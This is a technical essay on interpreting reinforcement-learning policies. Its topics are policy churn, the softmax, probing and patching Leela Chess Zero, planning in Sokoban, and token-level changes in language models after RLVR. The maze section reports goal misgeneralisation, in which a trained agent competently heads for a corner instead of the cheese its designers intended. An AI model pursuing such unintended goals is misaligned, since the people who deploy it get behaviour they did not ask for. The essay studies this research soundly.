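Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, treat churn mainly as a problem. They define it as the change in a network's outputs on a reference batch that shares no states with the training batch, which separates side effects from the intended update. In their analysis, churn in the value estimates changes which actions the policy favours, churn in the policy changes that policy's values, and both distort the next update. Their method, CHAIN, penalises changes to the outputs on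 a separate batch. They report less churn and better learning on several families of tasks, including simulated robots and small versions of Atari games. They also describe earlier work by Kapturowski and colleagues, who steadied an agent's behaviour by training a separate policy output to imitate the changing greedy policy.

The two papers disagree mostly about how much churn is useful. Schaul and colleagues' own results are consistent with removing a great deal of churn before exploration suffers, and the learning rule that reduced churn also raised performance.

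Churn also occurs in policies that choose actions by probability. In a preliminary experiment, Schaul and colleagues measured an actor-critic agent, which trains a policy and a value estimate together, and found rates comparable to those of the other agents. Its churn fell to zero by the end of training because the learning rate also fell to zero. A line can therefore go flat late in a run simply because the updates have become tiny. These figures should not be applied to AlphaZero, whose training batches were 128 times the size of DoubleDQN's and probably produced less noisy updates.

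### Steady drift and steep curves

A sudden rise in an action's probability often looks like a moment of discovery. But the softmax can produce a steep curve when nothing sudden has happened in the network. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) includes a proof about an idealised algorithm in which, as long as the action values stay fixed, the gap d between two logits grows by the same amount c at every update:

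d(n + 1) = d(n) + c

c = step size × difference in action value

Suppose a junction has two exits, north and east, and north's logit starts 8 below east's. Between each checkpoint and the next, north's logit rises by 0.4 relative to east's.

| Checkpoint | North's logit minus east's | Probability of north |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 15 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.88 |
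| 30 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.9997 |

More than three quarters of the probability moves between checkpoints 15 and 25. A reader of the probability plot would conclude that the agent discovered during this period that north was better, even though north was better by the same amount throughout training and the logits changed at a constant rate. Plain policy gradients can make the early flat part of the curve even longer because they update rarely tried actions more slowly.

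A large change in the logits can also be invisible in a plot of action probabilities. If north's logit lead grows from 5 to 9 between two checkpoints, its probability rises only from 0.993 to 0.9999, and the curve looks flat.

Plotting the logit differences shows whether the softmax explains a steep probability curve, and the published figures allow a rough version of this test for AlphaZero. Suppose Black's four familiar replies to 1. e4 all have one logit and the other 16 moves have another. If the two logits are equal, the four replies have 20% of the probability. To reach 80%, their logit must be ln 16, or 2.77, higher. If that lead had grown steadily from the start to step 60,000, the four replies would already have had 44% at step 25,000. McGrath and colleagues report a roughly uniform prior until then, so the lead itself must have grown faster afterwards.

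Faster growth in the logits still doesn't imply a sudden gain in knowledge. In the idealised AlphaZero example given earlier, where one move kept a fixed lead in value, the logit gap between the two moves grew by 0.99, 0.91 and 0.85 over three rounds of training, so the cycle of search and training did not speed up by itself. A more likely cause of the acceleration is that the value estimates came to favour the familiar replies more strongly, which could have happened gradually. If the lead in value grows steadily from zero, and each step widens the logit gap in proportion to that lead, the gap increases with the square of the number of steps. The four replies would then have 29% of the probability at step 25,000 and 80% at 60,000, which is close to the flat start and steep rise in the real curve.

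Evidence for a burst of learning therefore has to come from something other than the probabilities. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict chess concepts from the network's internal activations on a fixed set of human positions, and found that many became easier to predict from around 32,000 training steps. Kramnik's reading also points to large improvements between 16,000 and 64,000 steps. Together, these findings make a period of rapid learning plausible. The researchers acknowledge that the prediction test might detect something in the activations that merely correlates with a concept. The test's accuracy also has a maximum and, like a probability, can rise steeply while the underlying change is gradual.

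### Testing a claimed shift

To test a claim that the maze agent changed its preference from east to north at checkpoint 50, a researcher should compare checkpoints on fixed probe states. McGrath and colleagues used fixed opening positions and fixed sets of human games. Schaul and colleagues drew batches from an agent's memory, whose contents changed during training. Each batch gives a fair comparison of two networks on the same states, but a trend in churn between early and late training could partly come from the change in states.

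Neighbouring checkpoints provide a *noise floor*, the amount of change to expect during ordinary training. If the average total variation between checkpoints 49 and 50 is 0.08 over 200 probe junctions, and nearby pairs range from 0.05 to 0.09, then the change at checkpoint 50 is unremarkable, but a value of 0.30 would stand out. For a claim about one junction, the researcher should compute the floor at that junction, because the preferred action may flip at every update where two actions are nearly tied, while it stays the same in most other states.

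The baseline for judging a change in a policy's preferences should come from checkpoints as far apart as the ones being compared, taken from a period when the agent's scores were flat. In Schaul and colleagues' measurements of R2D2, the share of states with a different greedy action rose quickly over the first updates, then levelled off at between 20% and 60% in most games. The policy differed only slightly more after 100 updates than after 20. With a baseline of 6% measured across single updates, almost any two distant checkpoints would seem to show a major change.

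A real shift in preference should last. If the greedy action is east at checkpoint 49, north at 50 and east again at 51, the brief change is policy churn. Comparing the average probability of north over the five checkpoints before the claimed shift with the average over the five after it makes it easier to tell a lasting change from a brief one.

Repeating the run with other seeds shows whether the shift comes from the training method or is particular to one network. Two runs are too few, because if two replies are equally good and each run settles on one at random, two runs will agree half the time. Five runs will all agree only once in 16. The first and fourth AlphaZero runs both settled on 3...a6, and a researcher who had seen only those two might have called the preference stable. Even if every run agrees, the result applies only to the settings they shared, as McGrath and colleagues'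 warning about the onset shows.

The last test is whether the shift affects the reward. Schaul and colleagues use the term *null space* for the set of policies that have the same value in every state as a given policy. A policy can change a great deal within this set without becoming better or worse. For one probe state, the effect of a shift is:

change in expected return = sum of (p_new(a) − p_old(a)) × Q(a) over all actions a

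The action values must be measured with the same later behaviour, for example by forcing each first action and letting one checkpoint play on. If the probability of north rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the north and east exits are both worth 0.90, the expected return doesn't change. If east is worth 0.50 instead, the expected return rises by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In the Ruy Lopez, if 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 differed in value by 0.01 on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1, moving 87% of the probability from one to the other would change the expected result by less than 0.01. The agent's average score over whole episodes is a poor substitute for this calculation, because it may hide an important change in a state that the agent seldom reaches.

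## Experiments that change the input or the network

A plot across training can show when a preference appeared and whether it lasted, but not what the policy responds to, because two explanations of the policy may predict the same probabilities in every recorded state. An *intervention* is a change to the input or to the network's internal activations, chosen so that the explanations predict different results. The first section described a hypothetical agent trained in mazes whose exit always lay to the north, and a test that moved the exit to the south. Researchers have run a similar test on a real network.

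### Cheese near the corner

For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The agent starts at the bottom left. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and chooses whether to move in one of four directions or stand still. It earns a reward of 10 when the agent reaches the cheese. In the best-studied version, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right during training.

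Arrows of average movement would lead towards the top-right corner in every training maze. They would fit both an agent that seeks the cheese and one that heads for the corner and looks for the cheese only in the last few squares. We can't tell the two apart from the reward either, since many rewards can fit one policy.

Moving the cheese tests the two explanations and shows that neither is right. In some mazes the policy walks to the cheese, in others it passes the turning and continues towards the corner, and in a few it reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy still acts competently in new situations but towards something its designers did not intend.

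Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to predict which way the policy would go. The mazes have no loops, so any two squares have only one shortest route between them. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start out the same and split at one junction, the *decision square*. The researchers ran the policy in 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square or with the cheese in its training region. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

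They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Out of eleven features of the maze, three kept the same sign when the researchers refitted the model on 2,000 random splits of the data:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

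The policy was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these three features was large. Predictions using all three were correct in 82.4% of mazes, with nearly two fifths fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome. Most of the improvement depends on the first feature. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, whereas dropping either of the others lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

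The third feature is odd because walls make straight-line distance irrelevant to how soon the agent can collect its reward. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it. The evidence for this is thin. They repeated the regression on 13 networks, using about 550 mazes for each. The networks had been trained with the cheese placed in regions ranging from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 squares. The first two features had the expected sign in all 13 networks, but the third had no weight in three and the opposite sign in one.

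Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one. However, the regression would give the same result if the network followed a single rule that weighed the closeness of the cheese against a tendency to head for the corner. The regression shows that the choice is predictable, which rules out a policy that picks a destination at random. Determining whether the network contains anything like two separate goals would require examining its internal activations.

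### Editing the maze network

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called *channels*. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found eleven with high values where the cheese is. A channel can track the cheese without affecting the policy, so they tested these eleven by *resampling*. They ran the network on one maze, copied the eleven channels' values into a run on another maze, and let that second run continue.

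If the channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their values with those from another maze should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved. Over 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The channels therefore affect the choice mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

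A second, less favourable measurement averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes. Resampling from mazes with randomly placed cheese changed the probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Resampling eleven other channels, picked at random, changed them by only 0.5% to 0.6%. So resampling from mazes with the cheese in the same place, which should have been harmless, had more effect than disturbing unrelated channels. However, the average includes many corridor squares with only one sensible direction, where even a large change in the perceived location of the cheese might not affect the policy.

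Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. They set a single number in channel 55 to 5.5, at the point of the grid that corresponds to a chosen square. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although this edit changes one activation out of 32,768. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn and computed the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route from the start:

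score = [π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ)]^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

These scores are useful for comparing edits, but they are not success rates. If every step on a 20-step route had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete the route without a wrong or wasted step only 0.07% of the time. In practice, most steps are nearly certain and a few are unlikely, and an agent that takes a wrong turn can come back. Editing raised the score however far the target was from the route to the corner, but distant targets still scored lower. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's location.

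The last experiments add or subtract whole patterns of activation. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations with the cheese in the maze, recorded them again without it, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. Subtracting this vector in 100 mazes made the turn towards the cheese much less probable at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. They computed a similar vector for the corner, using a maze altered so that its top-right point lay higher. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

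A vector that measured how strongly the network favours the cheese should have an effect both when added and when subtracted. Mini and colleagues offer another reading, in which subtracting the vector keeps the cheese's location from reaching the rest of the network. After subtraction, the arrows were often the same as those for the maze without cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese positions in the two mazes were within about two squares of each other. The experiments give good evidence that the network computes where the cheese is and uses the result. They give much less evidence about why the agent goes past the cheese in some mazes and not in others.

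### Future moves inside Leela

The same problem is harder in chess. Suppose a policy network gives a high probability to a knight sacrifice that forces checkmate. The probability would be the same whether the network had computed the moves that follow or had learned that sacrifices in similar positions tend to win.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for the first explanation in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which they ran without tree search. The network is a transformer, the architecture that most language models use. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Each of its 15 layers has 24 *attention heads*, which copy information between squares.

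In one example, a knight moves to g6, the opponent's pawn must capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles with a single winning line. They removed the puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. Of the rest, they kept the ones that the full network solved, which left about 22,500.

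They used *activation patching*, which works as follows:

1. Make a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, that ruins the winning move. Keep only changes that strongly affect the full network and hardly affect the smaller one.
2. Run the network on the altered position and store its activations.
3. Run it on the original position, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the stored ones.
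4. Measure how far the log-odds of the winning move fall. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).)

Patching the square where the third move lands, in layer 10, lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, apart from the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

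In later layers, the landing square of the first move became the important one, so something must carry information to it from the landing square of the third move. Jenner and colleagues traced part of this transfer to one attention head in layer 12, L12H12. In each puzzle, they set to zero the single weight with which this head passes information from the third move's square to the first move's. This lowered the log-odds of the winning move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

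Other heads have patterns that match how a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed. They did the same for knights and bishops. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for a different piece had little effect, as expected if the network uses these heads to work out what a piece will attack after it moves.

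The third line of evidence is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict something from a network's activations (unrelated to probe states). The probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe alone would show only that the information is present, but patching and cutting show that the output depends on it.

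These results come from a selected set of positions, hard puzzles that the network solves. In 83% of them, the opponent replies by capturing on the square where the first move landed, typically because that move was a sacrifice. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the winning line in each puzzle, so they cannot say whether the network compares several lines, and they do not describe the algorithm it uses.

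Diogo Cruz continued this work in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025). He reports that the same network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at different distances, and that it processes alternative lines as well as the main one. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

### Puzzles solved and then lost

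Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which the network computes a winning line but its output does not favour that line. The earlier sections used their layer-by-layer readings to show that the ranking of moves changes while the entropy stays about the same. The readings also show which moves rise and fall.

The ordinary logit lens doesn't work well for Leela, because the network rescales its activations at every step and its output head was trained on activations that had been through all the rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore pass a layer's activations through the remaining layers, keeping the rescaling but setting to zero everything those layers would add.

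In one puzzle that the network solves, the winning move is a knight sacrifice on g3. Before the first layer, the most probable moves are queen moves with no particular merit. Captures lead in the early layers. The sacrifice ranks first at layer 6 with 27%, but a queen check that loses the queen overtakes it at layers 9 and 10, and a quiet rook move leads with 52% at layer 12. In the final output the sacrifice has 88%, and that distribution alone does not show how often the ranking changed.

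A second puzzle gives the opposite result. The winning move captures on f1 with the queen and forces checkmate on the next move. All other legal moves lose. The layers are numbered from 0, and the output follows the fifteenth.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
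| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

At layer 0, the network gives 46% to the queen capture that leads to mate, but it also gives 24% to a capture on h2 that loses the queen. It seems to give high probability to queen captures in general, so the 46% isn't evidence that it had already identified the mate. The reading at layer 12 is more informative, because the good capture has 88% and the bad one 3%. At layer 14, the move with the highest probability is a queen retreat.

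Sandmann and colleagues call such cases *forgotten puzzles*. They applied the filters of Jenner and colleagues to the same puzzle collection, but looked for puzzles that the reading at some intermediate layer solves and the output does not. They also required the output to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the winning line, once the earlier moves had been played. This condition excludes puzzles in which the network cannot follow the line at all. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the output solves.

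With 15 intermediate readings for every puzzle, some will rank the right move first by luck. Two results suggest that luck is not the main explanation. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, which moves information between squares. It was lost only in the feed-forward step that follows, which processes each square separately and is the last step of the computation. The losses also follow a pattern. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles and gives check in 76.9%, while in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

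The researchers then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test, judged by a threshold that a patch on a random square passes only 5% of the time. In the f1 puzzle, removing the one weight in L12H12 reduced the winning move's output probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so even the original 5.8% came largely from look-ahead.

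In a stricter test, Sandmann and colleagues checked whether look-ahead had put the correct move in first place. They used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the weight in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. Also cutting a corresponding weight in a second head raised this to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when they cut the strongest unrelated weight in each head. In the remaining puzzles the correct move stayed first, so it may have had other support. The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds because the information can reach the first move's square by other paths.

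For at least a substantial share of these puzzles, then, the network computed the winning continuation but assigned it a low probability. So a low probability in a plot of the policy is weak evidence that the network failed to find a move.

The network's computation was still incomplete. Its value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, was wrong in the same forgotten positions as the policy output, giving a win a probability of only 21.6% on average. That estimate rose to 75.6% after the winning move was played.

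The readings are somewhat uncertain because setting the later layers' contributions to zero puts the network in a condition that never occurs in play. An intermediate layer may also hold information in a form that a later layer has to convert before the output head can decode it correctly. Two checks are reassuring. The moves read from successive layers get steadily stronger, from a rating of 609 after layer 0 to 1,670 after layer 13, and treating the constant terms in the rescaling differently changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The last layer discards these solutions, yet it also adds much of the network's strength. Its feed-forward step has by far the largest output in the network, and including the layer raises the rating from 1,670 to 2,268.

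### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves, a habit that is usually right and happens to be wrong in these puzzles. To measure it, they used the scoring terms of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose programmers wrote separate formulas for king safety, threats and so on. For each layer they computed the average change that its preferred moves would bring about in a term:

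preference = sum of π(m) × (score after m − score before) over all legal moves m

If a layer gives probability 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 40 points and 0.3 to one that worsens it by 10, its preference for king safety is 28 − 3 = 25. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent or expose the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

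This trend fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, so the researchers steered the network. Using ordinary positions rather than puzzles, they calculated which direction in the activations would most increase the output's preference for a term, then pushed the activations the opposite way. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with a push half as long as the average activation. It recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

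On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles that the network had missed and lost 129 that the network had solved before. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply gains of roughly 280 out of about 450 forgotten puzzles and 240 out of about 690 never solved.

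Nearly half of the gains came from puzzles with no forgotten solution to restore. Steering seems to make the network more likely to play sharp moves in general, and sharp moves are often right in puzzles. The higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles suggests that caution suppresses solutions already present in the network, and steering in random directions achieved much less. But the 71.7% figure doesn't measure the share of forgotten puzzles that were forgotten because of caution. Winning sacrifices are far rarer in ordinary games than in puzzles, so less caution could easily make the network play worse in ordinary games.

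The experiment also depends on Stockfish's formulas, which look only one move ahead, as stand-ins for whatever the network represents. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but they ran the causal tests on only one network. They do not identify how the last layer suppresses the solutions.

### The training target and the search

In the forgotten puzzles, the low probability for the solution might be an accurate prediction rather than a mistake. Leela's policy learns to predict search visits, and in these positions the search might have spread its visits over many moves.

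In the 2026 revision of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The policy gave that move an average probability of 16.9%. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the distribution read from layer 13 was closer to the training target than the output.

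The network therefore failed by the standard it was trained to meet. These positions had probably never come up in training, so the network had to generalise from others where caution was the better choice. Similarly, the maze agent carried a habit from training into mazes where the habit no longer helped.

Leela normally searches before it moves. With enough simulations, it solved forgotten puzzles, but it needed more simulations with the output's prior than with the prior read from layer 13. The f1 puzzle shows why, assuming that every move looks equally good until the search tries it and that the quiet moves look no better afterwards. With layer 13's prior, which ranks the winning capture first at 30.6%, a search using the PUCT rule would try that capture first. With the output's prior, which gives the capture 5.8%, the search would run twelve simulations of other moves before trying it.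 The network's value output after the capture gives a 99.8% chance of winning, so nearly all later simulations would explore that move.

On puzzles that the network solves, the comparison gave the opposite result, and the prior from the network's output helped the engine. Removing the last layer from the whole system would therefore be a poor fix.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires planning. Two studies have looked for plans inside agents that learned the game by trial and error, with no search program and no instruction to plan.

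Bush, Chung and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trained probes on the agent's activations to predict, square by square, where it would later walk and which way it would push the boxes. The predicted routes formed a plan that the agent refined as it computed. The researchers could alter what the agent did by changing the activations to encode a different route, which is evidence that the plan guides its actions. The plans appeared during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computation before its first move.

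Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the mechanism in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026). In their network, certain channels store the plan directly. A high value at a square means that a box there will move in the direction assigned to that channel. The network's weights extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps so that another route can form.

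## Language models: comparing token preferences before and after training

A language model is a policy that writes text one *token* (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the actions are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and a softmax over the logits gives each token a probability. Adding the chosen token to the text produces the next state. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but a few of them usually get nearly all the probability.

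The starting point for reinforcement learning here is already a capable policy, unlike AlphaZero's random weights. This *base model* has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) then trains it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, has the model write a group of responses to each question, rewards each one with 1 or 0, and computes its advantage:

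advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a comma in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. The training signal therefore doesn't show which tokens mattered.

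Researchers look for those tokens afterwards by comparing the two models. One model generates a response. At each position, the researcher gives both models the text up to that point, the *prefix*, and records each model's distribution over the next token. The prefixes serve as probe states.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence at one position

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measure the difference at each position by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from the two models' distributions to the midpoint between them. The paper uses natural logarithms, so the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, or 0.69, for distributions with no token in common. Suppose only three tokens are possible after some prefix:

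| | "So" | "But" | "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After RLVR | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The KL divergence from the base model to the midpoint is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.133. The same sum for the trained model gives 0.117, and the average of the two is 0.125. The average is just above 0.1, the level at which Meng and colleagues count a position as highly divergent.

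The published divergences also depend on *top-p truncation*. The program keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.7, the setting for most of the study, the base model in the example keeps "So" and "But" while the trained model keeps "Wait" and "But", and the divergence rises from 0.125 to 0.45. Truncation can also hide a change. If a token's probability rises from 0.72 to 0.99, both truncated distributions give it a probability of 1 and the divergence is zero. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and found much the same pattern.

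### Where the distributions change

The main base model is Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The researchers compared it with two versions trained by RLVR. One, SimpleRL, used GRPO, and the other used DAPO, a variant that drops GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the base model and lets a token's probability rise further in each update. The models answered every problem in the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) 32 times, and the researchers took the prefixes from the trained models' responses.

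On AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues found similar sparsity in Qwen3-8B, Mistral-Small-24B and a smaller mathematics model. They also found it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Some of this sparsity comes from the softmax. Suppose training lowers the leading token's logit by 1 at every position. The divergence is about 0.03 where two tokens had a probability of 0.5 each, but about 0.0002 where the leading token had 0.999. Because language models are nearly certain at most positions, even the same logit change at every position would look sparse in a plot of divergence. The plots support the claim that the model's behaviour changed at few positions, but showing that training altered little else in the network would require examining the logits or the weights.

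The measure can also detect broader changes, as it did after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts. The researchers fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, another company's reasoning model. This produced many more highly divergent positions than DAPO did, and they occurred throughout the response. They conclude that sparsity isn't a general feature of fine-tuning. However, the model learned from its own responses in RLVR and from another model's in supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct responses would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the text.

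Within a response, the average divergence is highest near the beginning, falls through the middle and rises slightly at the end. Meng and colleagues connect the early peak with choices about how to approach the problem, and the late rise with the format of the answer and the decision to stop. Individual responses vary widely around this average and can have isolated spikes anywhere.

Even at positions where the base and trained models' token probabilities diverged sharply, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. At about 30% of them, it was also the base model's top token, so greedy decoding would have picked the same token before and after training. Only about 5% of DAPO's new top tokens had a probability below 0.01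 under the base model.

*Rebellious Student* (2026) finds that how much token preferences change depends on the training method. With the same threshold of 0.1, GRPO again stayed close to the base model at most positions, but RLRT, which uses a different objective, diverged from it at far more. At those divergent positions, the base and trained models shared only about half of their top 20 tokens. RLRT also turned tokens with a base probability below 0.001 into the most likely token more than ten times as often as the other methods did.

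### High-entropy tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the important positions in a response using entropy, which needs only one model. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, they measured it at over a million positions in Qwen3-8B's responses to AIME problems. More than half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672, which is nearly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.693 in natural logarithms). Words such as "however", "suppose" and "because" had high average entropy, while word endings and pieces of formulas had low entropy. The researchers call the high-entropy positions *forking tokens*.

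They then trained models with DAPO using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was higher than with training on all tokens: 70.7% against 66.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model, 64.4% against 61.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 54.2% against 53.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse. They also tried Llama-3.1-8B, from a different company, but found the comparison less convincing because both versions scored so low.

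These results fit the idea that forking tokens decide the course of the reasoning. They also follow in part from the policy-gradient update, which moves the chosen token's logit in proportion to 1 − π(A). The update is 500 times smaller for a token with a probability of 0.999 than for one with a probability of 0.5, so leaving out the confident positions discards little of the training signal. This explains why leaving them out does almost no harm, but not why it helped the larger models. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) reproduced the benefit in mathematics but not in visual reasoning, where training on the high-entropy tokens was consistently worse than training on all tokens and barely better than training on a random selection.

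Wang and colleagues also report that RLVR mostly preserves the pattern of entropy. In text from the trained model, 86.7% of the positions in the trained model's top fifth by entropy were also in the base model's top fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The entropy of confident positions hardly changed. Yet Meng and colleagues found that DAPO made large changes at some positions where the base model was confident. Both findings can be right, because if "So" has a probability of 0.9 and "But" 0.1, and training swaps the two, the entropy stays the same while the divergence is 0.37.

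How often the trained model's token preferences diverge from the base model's depends partly on a DAPO setting called the upper clip. Within an update, DAPO stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen by a set fraction, normally 28%. In an otherwise matched run with the limit lowered to 20%, preferences diverged at fewer positions, and the base model had been uncertain at most of them.

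### Entropy collapse

Average entropy over all positions often falls steeply during RLVR. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, call this *entropy collapse* and found it consistently in runs that did nothing to prevent it. An online summary of the paper from June 2025 lists eleven models from four families. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had dropped by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. A simple curve fits the relation between entropy H and performance R, where a and b are constants for each setup:

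R = −a × e^H + b

Once the entropy reaches zero, the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a.

To explain the collapse, Cui and colleagues derive an approximate rule. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) writes it as:

change in entropy ≈ −step size × covariance of log-probability and advantage

The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones. In the policy-gradient example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the update lowers the entropy from 1.49 to 1.22 bits if the most likely action succeeds, but raises it to 1.53 bits if the least likely one does. A competent base model is more often right when it chooses high-probability tokens, so the covariance stays mostly positive and the entropy keeps falling.

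Later work supports the rule. *Taming Extreme Tokens* reports that a small fraction of tokens dominated the covariance over 50 training steps of a small model. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds that covariance closely predicts the local change in entropy under six training objectives. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

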